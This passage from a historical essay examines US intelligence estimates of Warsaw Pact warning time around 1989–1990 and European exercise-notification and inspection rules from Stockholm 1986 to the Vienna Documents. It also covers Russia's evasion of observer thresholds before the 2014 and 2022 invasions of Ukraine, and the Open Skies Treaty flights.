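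The National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (April 1990) went further, concluding that the Pact's ability to attack NATO without reinforcements was "virtually eliminated". The council repeated the estimate of 40 to 50 days' warning, but based it on the military changes alone. It thought that political change in Eastern Europe had probably lengthened the warning time further, though it gave no new figure.

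The November study also concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies had been unable for several years to launch a massive attack quickly. If so, NATO had spent much of the decade preparing for a quick attack that the Pact could not launch, and this error began before Gorbachev's cuts.

The September update also supports this. It attributed the longer warning times that predated the cuts to changes in Soviet peacetime readiness, Moscow's perception that NATO was growing stronger, and a better American understanding of how the Soviets would go to war. The National Intelligence Council later explained that by 1985 the Soviets had accepted lower readiness in exchange for an army that would be more powerful once fully prepared. Their forces in Central Europe were about 170,000 soldiers short of wartime strength.

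An exchange of data in 1985 might have helped correct the error sooner, particularly if it had covered how many soldiers each division had. But analysts already knew in 1984 that the divisions were undermanned and that reservists would need a month of training. At that point, NATO's practice of planning around the fastest attack that the facts allowed was a bigger problem than a shortage of facts.

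### Watching the tanks leave

Gorbachev's withdrawals are a useful test of openness because the Soviets made many statements about them, but there was no agreed procedure for checking them. The US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (October 1989) compared the statements with the withdrawals and noted that the Soviets were under no formal obligation and could change the plan as they went.

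American counts largely supported the Soviet figures for tank withdrawals. Soviet spokesmen said that between 2,700 and 3,100 tanks had left Eastern Europe and Mongolia, while the Americans counted 2,700 to 2,800 leaving Eastern Europe alone. The Soviets claimed to have withdrawn slightly fewer combat aircraft than the Americans estimated.

Soviet statements about what would happen to the tanks were much less reliable. In January 1989 Marshal Akhromeyev said that the army would destroy all 5,000. In May the new chief of the General Staff reserved the right to keep them, and in July the defence minister said that some were going to units inside the Soviet Union. The American analysts found that the army was using the tanks from Eastern Europe to replace much older models, some from the 1950s, instead of destroying them. Spokesmen had also promised that whole divisions would leave, but most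 of the departing divisions' artillery and troop carriers stayed behind to strengthen the divisions that remained.

The analysts asked whether there was "less here than meets the eye" and decided there was not. Half of the tanks would be gone from Central Europe whatever happened to them afterward, and extra infantry and guns could not fully make up for that. The contradictory statements therefore did little to weaken the warning estimate, which depended on where the tanks were.

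The analysts could follow the withdrawals through their own monitoring. They reported, for example, that 36 rocket launchers had been observed on railway wagons, apparently leaving East Germany, but they did not name the source. It may have been a satellite or the Western liaison officers who were allowed to tour East Germany under agreements from the 1940s. Those agreements were a form of openness, but they had been in place throughout the years when NATO feared a sudden attack, so they cannot explain why the fear receded in 1989.

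American observation confirmed the Soviet cuts but did not cause them. If the Soviets had kept their tanks in place, better photographs would have shown NATO the same 10,600 tanks. Gorbachev's announcement, however, told analysts what force to expect at the end of 1990, so in September 1989 they could estimate how much warning NATO would have once the cuts were made. They qualified the estimate with the words "if completed", and by the following April they expected the Soviets to finish on schedule.

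### Agreement on warning time without agreement on motives

The agencies could accept the new figures without trusting Gorbachev. In the February estimate, most of them judged that he was cutting forces mainly to free money and labour for the civilian economy. The director of the DIA disagreed, and thought the Soviet slogan of "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough force to repel an attack but not to launch one, served primarily to prepare the ground for arms reduction proposals, raise Western hopes and weaken support for modernizing NATO's weapons. He expected the Soviets to return to their old ways if Gorbachev failed to get what he wanted by the mid-1990s. He considered what had stayed the same in Soviet policy as important for US defence planning as what had changed.

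Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, had similar doubts. According to Fischer's *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, he worried that the Soviets might induce the United States to disarm while leaving their own military structure intact.

Yet the DIA took part in the September update, and the Los Angeles Times listed it among the agencies that agreed on 33 to 44 days. This is consistent with its reported refusal to lower its SS-20 estimate the year before. A declaration could not rule out hidden missiles, but a tank division that has left East Germany needs time to come back whatever its government intends. Removing the tanks, unlike listing them, therefore let agencies agree on a longer warning time even if they disagreed about Soviet motives.

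### What the analysts expected from a treaty

In August 1989, while the CFE negotiations were under way, analysts from across the intelligence agencies met three times to discuss what Europe would look like after a treaty. Three of the Director of Central Intelligence's senior officers summarized the results in a September memorandum, *The Post-CFE Environment in Europe*, which they warned was speculative.

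The analysts expected the threat to NATO to fall because the Pact would have fewer weapons. Under its own proposal, the Pact would give up nearly half of its ability to reinforce an attack from the territory between the Atlantic and the Urals, and it could not quickly rebuild that ability. A surprise attack on all of Western Europe would become even less likely, although a small one with limited aims would remain possible. The memorandum does not mention inspections or data exchanges as a reason for the reduced threat.

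The analysts may still have valued verification, even though they did not mention it. They were asked to assume a treaty, and they reasoned as if the Soviets would obey it. In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council's analysts stated this assumption explicitly when they made a similar judgement conditional on the Soviets destroying the equipment, which somebody would have to check. But even on this reading, the cuts lengthened the warning time, and openness served to protect that benefit.

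The September update raised one case in which inspections could have mattered more. The Soviets might respond to lower limits by keeping their remaining divisions fully manned and giving them the newest weapons. Such an army could attack for limited aims with about as little warning as NATO was used to. A tank count would not reveal the change, but an inspector walking through a barracks might notice that it was full. The analysts doubted that the Soviets would find such an attack worth the risk of nuclear war.

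The CFE data exchange and inspections came too late to influence the September 1989 estimate. Rules for announcing and observing exercises had been in force since 1987 and may have added to the "improved understanding" of Soviet mobilization that the analysts mentioned, but the released text does not mention those rules.

### The end of the alliance in the East

The revolutions in Eastern Europe removed the threat of an attack at two weeks' notice, which the tank withdrawals had reduced but not quite eliminated. East European armies made up nearly half of the Pact's first wave in Central Europe, and Soviet reinforcements would have had to cross Poland and Czechoslovakia by road and rail. In 1984 American analysts had thought these armies would at least start a war when Moscow told them to. By April 1990 the Soviets could count on neither the armies nor the railways, and had agreed to remove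 all their forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991.

The National Intelligence Council wrote that these events had an even greater effect than the cuts, and that the Pact no longer posed a significant offensive threat to NATO. The September tables had still included an attack with untrained reservists after two or three weeks' preparation as something the Soviets might conceivably attempt, but it was hard to imagine them doing so across countries that wanted them to leave.

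The withdrawal of Soviet tanks made the likely attack much slower and ruled out an attack from a standing start, which had never been very plausible. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact removed the possibility of a fast attack, which NATO's planners had previously been unable to rule out. The two causes were related, since a Soviet government willing to withdraw tanks was also less likely to use them against a revolution, but the analysts had already reached their figure of 40 to 50 days when most of the revolutions began.

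### NATO as Soviet planners saw it

Soviet planners seem to have made worst-case assumptions too. Most of the evidence for this comes from American estimates, not from the General Staff's records, so it shows what US analysts believed about them.

In 1984 those analysts reported that Pact planners believed the United States could send six divisions and 60 aircraft squadrons to Europe within 10 days, and that NATO could add about 50 divisions within 30 days. The planners also saw NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe as a profound threat and doubted that they could find and destroy them all. These beliefs gave them reasons both to attack early, before the reinforcements arrived, and not to attack at all.

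By 1989 the Soviets thought NATO's conventional forces had become much harder to beat. They had once planned on rapid breakthroughs but now spoke of "gnawing through" one defensive line after another. They also worried that improvements in NATO's forces had reduced the warning they would get of a Western attack, although they generally dismissed the idea of a massive attack without a prior crisis. The Soviet estimate of warning time may well have been shrinking while NATO's was growing.

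Soviet planners thought NATO was strong, so they wanted a larger and better-prepared force before attacking, which gave NATO more warning. The American analysts cautioned that if NATO cut its forces unilaterally, the Soviets might decide that a smaller attack would be enough, and the warning time would shrink again. The new figures were therefore a poor argument for large NATO cuts unless the Soviets made cuts too.

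### From warning time to strategy

NATO governments began to act on the longer warning time before CFE inspections began. At their London summit in July 1990, they announced that the alliance would field smaller active forces, lower the readiness of some units and rely more on building up larger forces if needed. They tied these changes to the departure of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe and to the coming treaty. A month later, President Bush announced that US active forces would shrink by about a quarter by 1995. He argued that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with little or no warning was less likely than at any time since the Second World War.

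On 8 November 1990, during the Kuwait crisis, Bush announced that he was sending an American army corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf. This would have been very hard to justify under the two-week scenario. Fischer credits both the collapse of the Warsaw Pact and the CFE treaty with making such moves possible. The collapse better explains this one, because the CFE countries had not yet signed the treaty or exchanged any data.

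NATO wrote the change into its strategy a year later, in the Strategic Concept that its leaders adopted in Rome in November 1991. According to the document, the threat of a simultaneous, full-scale attack on all of NATO's European fronts had effectively gone, the risk of a surprise attack in Central Europe had fallen substantially, and the minimum warning time had grown. NATO would no longer keep a continuous line of forces along the old border between East and West Germany. By the middle of the decade the United States had reduced its troops in Europe from over 300,000 to about 100,000.

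The Strategic Concept gave openness some credit. It said that arms control, including the CFE treaty's verification rules, would bring unprecedented military transparency to Europe and so increase predictability and mutual confidence. This was a prediction, since the first inspections under the treaty were still eight months away. But NATO's leaders were about to send home forces that would take months to bring back, so they had reason to want a reliable way of learning if the Soviet tanks returned.

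## Announcing and inspecting exercises from Stockholm to Ukraine

An army can shorten its enemy's warning time by calling its preparations an exercise. Its troops then have an innocent reason to leave their barracks and gather near a border, and a neighbour who has watched many harmless exercises may react too late. In the summer of 1968, Soviet-led forces held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it in August. Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* recounts how the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland's borders in 1981 to intimidate reformers there. Some Soviet leaders may in turn have taken NATO's Able Archer exercise for preparation for a real attack, although Thomas Hughes, who studies military exercises, notes that scholars still debate how worried they were.

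An army can use the same tanks for an exercise and an invasion, so counting weapons does not remove the fear of invasion. From 1975, European governments tried to reduce that fear by announcing their exercises and, later, by letting one another's officers watch and inspect them.

### The Stockholm rules

The first rules were weak. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the 35 countries of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. On Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometres of the European border. Hosts could choose whether to invite observers, and nobody had a right to check an announcement. Rotfeld, in *CSBMs in Europe*, considered these measures more political and psychological than military. Critics thought the measures might help an attacker, which could announce an exercise, invite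 observers and strike once its neighbours had relaxed.

The same countries opened talks on stricter rules in Stockholm in January 1984. Success looked doubtful until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept on-site inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State. The delegations finished on 22 September, three days late, having stopped the conference clock to meet the deadline officially. Their agreement, the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), was a political commitment rather than a treaty. It took effect in January 1987 and covered Europe as far as the Urals.

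A country now had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, organized as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. The threshold was 3,000 troops for parachute drops and landings from the sea. Western negotiators had wanted a lower general threshold, but one of them told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that too much had been achieved to fail over a couple of thousand men.

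Each November the countries also had to exchange calendars of the exercises they planned for the following year. They were not allowed to hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, and they had to announce one with more than 75,000 a year before that calendar was due. The three-front attack in the 1984 warning estimate would have needed many times 75,000 soldiers. To assemble such a force under cover of a lawful exercise, Moscow would have had to announce the exercise more than a year in advance.

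If an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, the host had to invite two observers from every other country. It gave them a map and daily briefings, drove them around and let them talk to commanders and soldiers. But the host also decided where they went and could obscure what they were seeing. Critics complained in 1989 that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify the regiments they were watching.

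Inspections gave visitors more freedom. A country that doubted whether another was obeying the rules could name an area and demand to see it. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the inspectors into the country within 36. A team of up to four then had 48 hours to inspect the area by land, by air or both, with its own cameras and binoculars. The host could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the visit because of the dispute. It could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places, though it was supposed to keep these areas small.

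Inspectors could have arrived well before the Pact could have prepared a three-front attack, but they could have done little about an attack from a standing start.

Darilek describes the dilemma that the rules were supposed to create for an attacker. If he admitted observers and inspectors, they might notice his preparations, or he might have to weaken them to avoid detection. If he kept the observers and inspectors out, his refusal would warn the defender. Some experts replied that a determined attacker could keep to the calendar, accept several inspections and still achieve surprise, while others thought the risk of discovery was too great.

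Under the Stockholm rules, no country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Allies could have used up one another's quotas with friendly inspections. The signatories promised not to do this, and the Warsaw Pact countries declared that they would not inspect each other.

The second gap was an exemption for alerts. Armies test their readiness by ordering units out without warning, which they could not do if they had to announce the exercise to 34 other governments six weeks earlier. For these exercises a country only had to notify the others when the troops began to move, and it did not have to invite observers unless the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek thought that large alerts could still be staged "with impunity" in a crisis, and a country that had already accepted its quota of three inspections could refuse more. *Accord at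 Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, therefore went too far in claiming that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection.

### The Vienna Documents

The CSCE countries revised these rules in Vienna in 1990, 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995 and now has 57 members. The table gives the thresholds for ordinary land exercises, mostly from Lachowski's *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (2004).

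| Document | Advance notice | Host must announce from | Host must invite observers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | 21 days | over 25,000 troops | no obligation |
| Stockholm 1986, Vienna 1990 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops |
| Vienna 1992 | 42 days | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Vienna 1994, 1999 and 2011 | 42 days | as in 1992, or 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | as in 1992, or 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |

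The 1990 document also introduced a yearly exchange of information about forces, and visits to check it. It gave governments a formal way to ask about unusual military activity, and the other side had to explain the activity within 48 hours. In November 1990, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland announced they were ready to inspect any participating country, including their own nominal allies. From 1992 a country could hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops every two years, and from 1999 only one every three years.

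By the late 1990s the thresholds were too high for most of Europe's shrinking armies. France, Germany and Poland proposed in 1997 that countries should announce exercises with as few as 5,000 troops. The following year Ukraine proposed that observers should attend exercises with at least 9,000. Neither proposal passed. NATO governments had argued earlier in the decade that lower thresholds would interfere with daily training. Russia wanted to include naval exercises, and the United States, which had the most to lose, was the main opponent. According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, that edition ended an 11-year deadlock but made mostly procedural changes.

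### What the early exercises and inspections changed

American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Soviet inspectors soon went to NATO countries. These visits became routine, and OSCE countries carried out an average of about 90 a year between 1992 and 2012, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*.

Meanwhile there were fewer exercises to inspect. Lachowski counts 48 exercises in 1987 that were large enough to announce, 25 by the Warsaw Pact and 21 by NATO. The total fell to 39 in 1988, 27 in 1989 and 10 in 1990. It then stayed below ten, even though the 1992 document required countries to announce smaller exercises. Lachowski attributes the decline to better political relations, smaller armies and budgets, new military doctrines, public annoyance at the burden of manoeuvres, and a shift to computer simulations. Planners who worried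 about an exercise turning into an attack had fewer large ones to watch, but mostly for reasons other than the rules.

The declassified American estimates do not show that defence staffs dropped a worst-case assumption because of an announcement or an inspection. Officers who had watched Soviet divisions in the field may have contributed to the longer warning time estimated in September 1989, but tank withdrawals account for most of the increase.

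The Stockholm Document most clearly influenced other agreements. It required host governments to organize inspections of foreign troops on their soil, and the negotiators of the INF Treaty copied this principle a year later, according to Bange's *A Swan Song*. The Soviet military also had to admit American inspectors in August 1987, before Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which brought them in by the hundred. The Stockholm rules may therefore have done more for transparency by giving governments practice with inspections than through anything inspectors learned about a particular exercise.

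### Zapad and the exercises below the threshold

Russia learned to hold very large exercises without inviting the observers that such exercises required. Its strategic exercises rotate among military districts and are named after compass points or regions, such as Zapad ("west"), Vostok ("east") and Kavkaz ("Caucasus"). NATO (2017) compared the numbers the Russian defence ministry announced with estimates of how many troops took part.

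| Exercise | Announced troops | Estimated troops |
|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

The announced figures follow the thresholds suspiciously closely. The one for Kavkaz 2008 was just under 9,000, the level at which Russia would have had to announce the exercise. Those for the Zapad exercises and Kavkaz 2016 were all slightly under 13,000, the level at which it would have had to invite observers. Russia was much less shy about Vostok 2014, which took place beyond the Urals, where the rules did not apply. (If the other countries had accepted Ukraine's proposal of 1998, Russia would have had to invite observers to Zapad 2013 and Zapad 2017 on its own figures, or else announce still smaller ones.)

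The Western estimates are not exact counts, and NATO did not explain how analysts reached them. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what belongs to an exercise. *Under the Gun* (Gressel 2018) describes how Russia would present one large war game as several smaller events, each below the threshold: a surprise mobilization, a counter-terrorism exercise, the main manoeuvre, a combined attack, a defensive exercise with the Northern Fleet, long-range bomber flights and a drill for the nuclear missile forces. This exploited the wording of the rules, which since Stockholm had applied to troops in a single activity under a single operational command. A defence ministry could give each part its own name and commander and claim to follow the letter of the document, even though its General Staff was practising a whole war.

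Russia had used a version of this trick before 2004, in a dispute over an exercise in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Critics alleged that the exercise had involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts, and Russia answered that it had not reached the threshold. Switzerland asked Russia for a similar clarification in February 2004 and got a similar response.

Russia also made heavy use of the exemption for alerts. According to NATO, some of its surprise exercises involved about 150,000 troops. Splitting surprise exercises into smaller ones helped Russia avoid inviting observers, because the exemption from inviting them expires after 72 hours, but they must then be invited only if a single exercise is still above the threshold.

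NATO complained that Russia had announced over 4,000 exercises in one year, more than ten times as many as the alliance and its members, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Pushes Back on Exercising Report*. Most of the Russian exercises must have been small, but other countries could demand only three inspections a year to check on them. NATO was objecting to a report that it thought treated the two sides' exercises as equivalent. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, argued that both sides' changed exercises were sustaining tension in Europe, and that Russia made this worse by not announcing some of its own.

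The Zapad 2017 exercise shows how secrecy can produce worst-case assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Russia and Belarus held it from 14 to 20 September against fictional Western countries and called it purely defensive (The Strategist, *Zapad 2017*, 2017). Many Western analysts feared that Russia would use it as a pretext for an attack or leave troops in Belarus permanently, but Russia did neither. *Beyond Zapad 2017* (Litzenberger, 2017) argues that these fears were a direct consequence of Russia's persistent lack of transparency. Russia's seizure of Crimea three years earlier also contributed to them, and observers at Zapad could not have changed that. But observers could have reported roughly how many troops were there and whether they were preparing to leave.

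### Crimea in March 2014

On 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in the following days. Gressel concludes that Russia used surprise exercises to mobilize for the annexation, and that its later manoeuvres near the border tied down Ukrainian units that Kyiv needed against insurgents in the Donbas. He adds that Russia had used the Kavkaz exercise in 2008 to put troops in position against Georgia. In these cases the old fear that exercises could hide preparations for an attack was correct.

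Ukraine responded by inviting other countries to see the situation for themselves. According to the OSCE, the Vienna Document encourages governments to host such visits to dispel concerns about their military activities. Unarmed officers and officials from about 30 countries began arriving on 5 March. They could move around mainland Ukraine, but armed men turned them back at the checkpoints leading into Crimea and on 8 March fired warning shots.

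The visitors therefore saw only the places that Ukraine's government controlled, and not the one they most needed to see. The rules were written for cases where the government that owned a territory could let visitors into it. Ukraine had consented, but Russia denied that the men at the checkpoints were its soldiers. The OSCE then sent a much larger mission of unarmed civilian monitors to eastern Ukraine, up to 700 people according to Bange, but it was responding to a conflict that had already begun.

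Foreign inspectors, including Ukrainians, also visited Russian regions near the border in March. Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said even the Ukrainians had agreed that no major military activity was taking place there. In early April, however, NATO's commander in Europe estimated that Russia had about 40,000 troops near the border.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. A small team had two days in a limited area to find out whether Russia was holding an exercise that it should have announced, not to count every soldier along a border of nearly 2,000 kilometres. Several brigades camped in different districts could seriously threaten Ukraine without any inspector finding 9,000 troops in one exercise. Ukraine and its partners also flew over the area under the Open Skies Treaty, and these flights could cover more ground.

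### The requests of 2021 and 2022

In spring 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops toward Ukraine and described this as training and readiness checks on its own territory. In April Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activity to ask for an explanation. Russia did not give the explanation Ukraine wanted and stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then called. Later that month Russia announced that the exercises were over but left much of the equipment near the border.

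The build-up resumed in the autumn. Latvia asked to inspect part of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, near Ukraine and Belarus, from 24 to 29 January 2022, but Russia refused, citing COVID-19. The rules allowed for force majeure, an event beyond the host's control that makes an inspection impossible. But Latvia's defence ministry pointed out that the pandemic had not stopped the exercise itself, and Defence Minister Artis Pabriks called the reason "a poor excuse", according to *Vienna Document*. Inspectors had also shown that they could work during the pandemic. American and Russian personnel carried out an inspection in northern Germany in August 2020, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), part of the US Defense Department. Infections were more widespread in January 2022, however, so Russia's reason was not absurd.

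By then Russia was also moving troops into Belarus for a joint exercise. NATO's secretary general said in early February that he expected about 30,000 there, over three times the number that would require an announcement. On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus how many troops and weapons were involved. The next day Ukraine asked Russia to explain its activities near the border and in Crimea. On 13 February Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba said Russia had not replied, and he called for a meeting within 48 hours.

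The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian defence minister announced that it would continue. Four days later Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and headed for Kyiv, which was almost exactly what the negotiators in Stockholm had wanted to prevent.

### Refusal as a warning

The negotiators hoped that a refusal would alert the defender, much as the CIA's Richard Kerr thought repeated refusals under the CFE treaty would raise suspicion. Russia refused an inspection a month before it invaded, so one could conclude that this part of the system worked. How much a refusal should worry a defender, however, depends on how often the country would refuse if it were *not* planning to attack:

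*odds of attack after a refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if planning to attack ÷ chance of refusal if not)*

Russia's long habit of evasion made its refusals of inspections less informative. It had avoided observers at Zapad 2013 and Zapad 2017, and neither exercise had turned into an invasion of a neighbour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack and that an attacker would refuse an inspection nine times out of ten. If a peaceful government would refuse only one time in ten, a refusal raises the chance of attack to about 69 percent. If a secretive but peaceful government would refuse six times out of ten, a refusal raises it to only about 27 percent.

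The timing also makes the refusal less likely to have been a source of warning. American officials, relying on satellites and other intelligence, had been saying publicly since early December 2021 that Russia might invade early in the new year. French analysts thought an invasion would be too damaging for Moscow, as General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, admitted afterwards. Both governments knew about the refusal, but it evidently did not bring them into agreement, because they disagreed mainly about Russia's intentions and each could fit the refusal to what it already believed.

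Hughes's *Rough communication* reaches a similar conclusion about earlier exercises. NATO complained more about Russia ignoring the agreed measures than about the loss of warning, and it still understood what Russian forces could do. It treated the missing announcements as evidence of bad faith, which added to its sense that the threat was immediate. A refusal may therefore change a planner's view of a government more than of a particular exercise. It can also help a defender who already suspects an attack persuade allies, because the public can understand a refusal more easily than a satellite photograph.

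### What remains of the rules

Russia suspended its participation in the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it for good that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Because of their conflict, Armenia and Azerbaijan only partly follow the Vienna Document. Most other countries still exchange information and accept inspections. In the last serious attempt to modernize the rules, in 2019, Germany and 33 other countries submitted a package of changes, which Russia rejected outright.

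Observers returned to a Zapad exercise in September 2025, when Belarus invited them to the part it hosted. Representatives of 23 countries came, including officers from the United States and two other NATO members, Turkey and Hungary. Belarus had said that about 7,000 troops would take part on its territory, while Putin put the total for the whole exercise at 100,000. The observers could therefore check at most Belarus's figure, and only at places Belarus had chosen. Russia no longer accepted any obligation to show them the rest of the exercise.

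### Stability in fair weather and foul

Supporters credit these measures with more than detecting attacks. Alyson Bailes, who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute when it published Lachowski's study, wrote in its preface that they had eased tension between the blocs and helped the Soviet Union and its alliance to end without military incident. She also thought they had taught the new armies of Eastern Europe responsible habits and helped to stabilize relations in the former Yugoslavia. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) similarly credits the OSCE's agreements with creating a culture of openness between states. On this view, a defence ministry that receives dozens of routine announcements a year learns what its neighbours normally do and is less likely to panic when it sees a column of tanks.

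This is plausible for 1989 to 1991, when a nervous commander might easily have misread troop movements across half a continent. But it is hard to prove, because nobody can identify a war that an announcement prevented. Lachowski himself doubts that these measures led directly to the CFE treaty, and gives more credit to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. That change could also explain why the period was so peaceful.

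Sceptics say the measures work only when governments hardly need them. Bailes herself called them most impotent in the "foul weather" of conflict. In 1999, Russia notified other countries of its operations in Chechnya, and NATO did the same for its build-up in Albania and Macedonia during the Kosovo crisis. But officials who reviewed the rules the following year concluded that countries could not fully apply them in such conditions, and some governments insisted on exceptions for operational security.

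Gressel goes further, arguing that unpredictability is one of Russia's advantages over the West, so Moscow has no reason to give it up. He wants European countries to rearm first, which he thinks would make Russia willing to negotiate. His argument explains Russia's behaviour after 2008 better than misunderstanding does. It also fits 1986, since by his account the Soviet Union accepted arms control partly because it feared it could not keep up with Western military technology.

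NATO has responded to Russia's surprise exercises by putting more forces near its eastern borders. The annexation of Crimea was probably the bigger reason, so this does not prove that missing announcements led to worst-case planning. But there is better evidence that unannounced exercises made NATO planners more fearful than that announced ones made them less fearful in the late 1980s.

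## Open Skies flights and what they added to satellites

The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over their neighbours and photograph their tanks, even when those neighbours kept their exercises below the notification thresholds. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed such flights in 1955, but Moscow refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It took effect in 2002 and grew to 34 members.

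There is little sign that the flights changed what any member planned for, even among the allies that had no satellites of their own.

### How a flight worked

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights based roughly on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member. Germany, France, Ukraine and four others had to accept 12 each, and Portugal only two. No country could make more flights than it had to accept or use more than half of another country's quota. These figures come from *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), which Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, wrote for the Berlin research institute SWP.

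The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airfield and revealed their route only after they arrived. The host could change the route for flight safety or because of force majeure, but could not close any part of its territory. The flight could begin 24 hours after the visitors submitted the route, and they had to finish within 96 hours of arriving. A host knew at least four days ahead that an aircraft was coming, but might have only one day's warning of where it would go. The Congressional Research Service (2016) pointed out that the notice gave hosts time to suspend sensitive exercises. Richter thought it too short for major troop movements. Both are probably right, since a commander can cover a new radar in an afternoon but would not have time to withdraw a division.

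The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from an infantry fighting vehicle. The aircraft could not record radio or radar signals. Members certified each aircraft and its sensors in advance. Officers from the host country checked the equipment before takeoff and flew with the visitors. Afterwards every member received a report of the mission and could buy the pictures.

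Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. About 500 were over Russia and Belarus, and the United States took part in about 200 of those. Russia made about 70 flights over the United States between 2002 and 2016. The researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt obtained the full flight records from a NATO source and calculated that about 94 percent of all flights were over Europe, including Russia. Their figures appear in *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico. NATO allies did not inspect one another, so in practice the treaty mostly let Western countries watch Russia and Russia watch Europe.

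### Planners with satellites and planners without

When the US Senate considered the Open Skies Treaty in September 1992, officials and outside experts broadly agreed that the United States would learn little new about military forces from Open Skies flights, according to congressional testimony by Woolf (2019). They thought the same of Russia, which also had good satellites.

In *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (2020), an article by Reif and Bugos in the magazine Arms Control Today, a former senior official described some uses the Americans found for the pictures. Aircraft could follow a Russian railway line that was hard to photograph in one satellite pass, which helped analysts understand how Russia might move troops or nuclear warheads. Crews also photographed sites that American inspectors were due to visit under nuclear treaties. Such pictures could refine existing estimates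 but were unlikely to overturn them.

Most other members had no reconnaissance satellites. *An Open Question* (Frank, 2020) quotes Secretary of State James Baker, who wrote in 1992 that the treaty would give every member, "regardless of size, a direct role" in gathering information about forces that worried it. Without flights, a small country's defence ministry had to rely largely on what Washington chose to share. It might reasonably wonder what Washington had left out, particularly if the Americans also wanted it to spend more on defence. An officer who had been on the aircraft knew where it had flown and what the cameras had recorded.

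However, the allies still depended partly on Washington. Many members, including the Baltic states, had no aircraft of their own for these flights, and Germany had none for more than two decades after its only one crashed in 1997. The United States planned to share all 16 of its flights over Russia in 2017 with allies or partners, according to Arms Control Wonk (2018), but flew only 13 missions with its ageing aircraft. An ally might therefore need an American aircraft to collect images, though it could interpret them without American help.

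### Over Russia and Ukraine in 2014

In March 2014, while Russia was taking over Crimea, Ukraine invited other treaty members to make "extraordinary" flights outside the normal quotas. *Ukraine Crisis Has Triggered Unprecedented Spying From the Sky* (Koren, 2014) reports that nobody had used this provision before. Ukraine wanted to know whether Russian forces had moved beyond Crimea, and also asked Russia for a special flight over Russian territory.

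| Date in 2014 | Who took part | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Sweden, Norway, Belgium, Britain | Kyiv to Odesa |
| 14 March | United States, Canada, Estonia | Ukraine's border with Russia |
| About 20 March | Ukraine, with one American and one Canadian | Russia, near the Ukrainian border |
| 24 March | United States, Germany | Russian–Ukrainian border |
| 21–25 April | United States, Czech Republic | Russia, along the Ukrainian border |

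The German and American flight produced the most useful evidence. Koren reports that its pictures helped confirm Russian military activity around Belgorod, Boguchar and Rostov that Moscow had denied. Western countries made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July. In April a White House spokeswoman said the flights over Russia were providing "useful insights" into military activity near Ukraine, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Flying Blind*.

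These insights probably did not change the American assessment. On 7 April Daniel Baer, the US ambassador to the OSCE, told its members that the Russian force looked designed to intimidate Ukraine or to attack it at short notice. He based this on the number, types and locations of the units, including some near Klimovo, barely 20 kilometres from the border. In the speech, published as Baer (2014), *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, he cited no treaty flight as evidence but asked Russia to allow more of them. The United States could have made the same assessment from its satellites. A German or Estonian planner had more to gain from the flights, but none of these accounts names a government that revised an estimate because of one.

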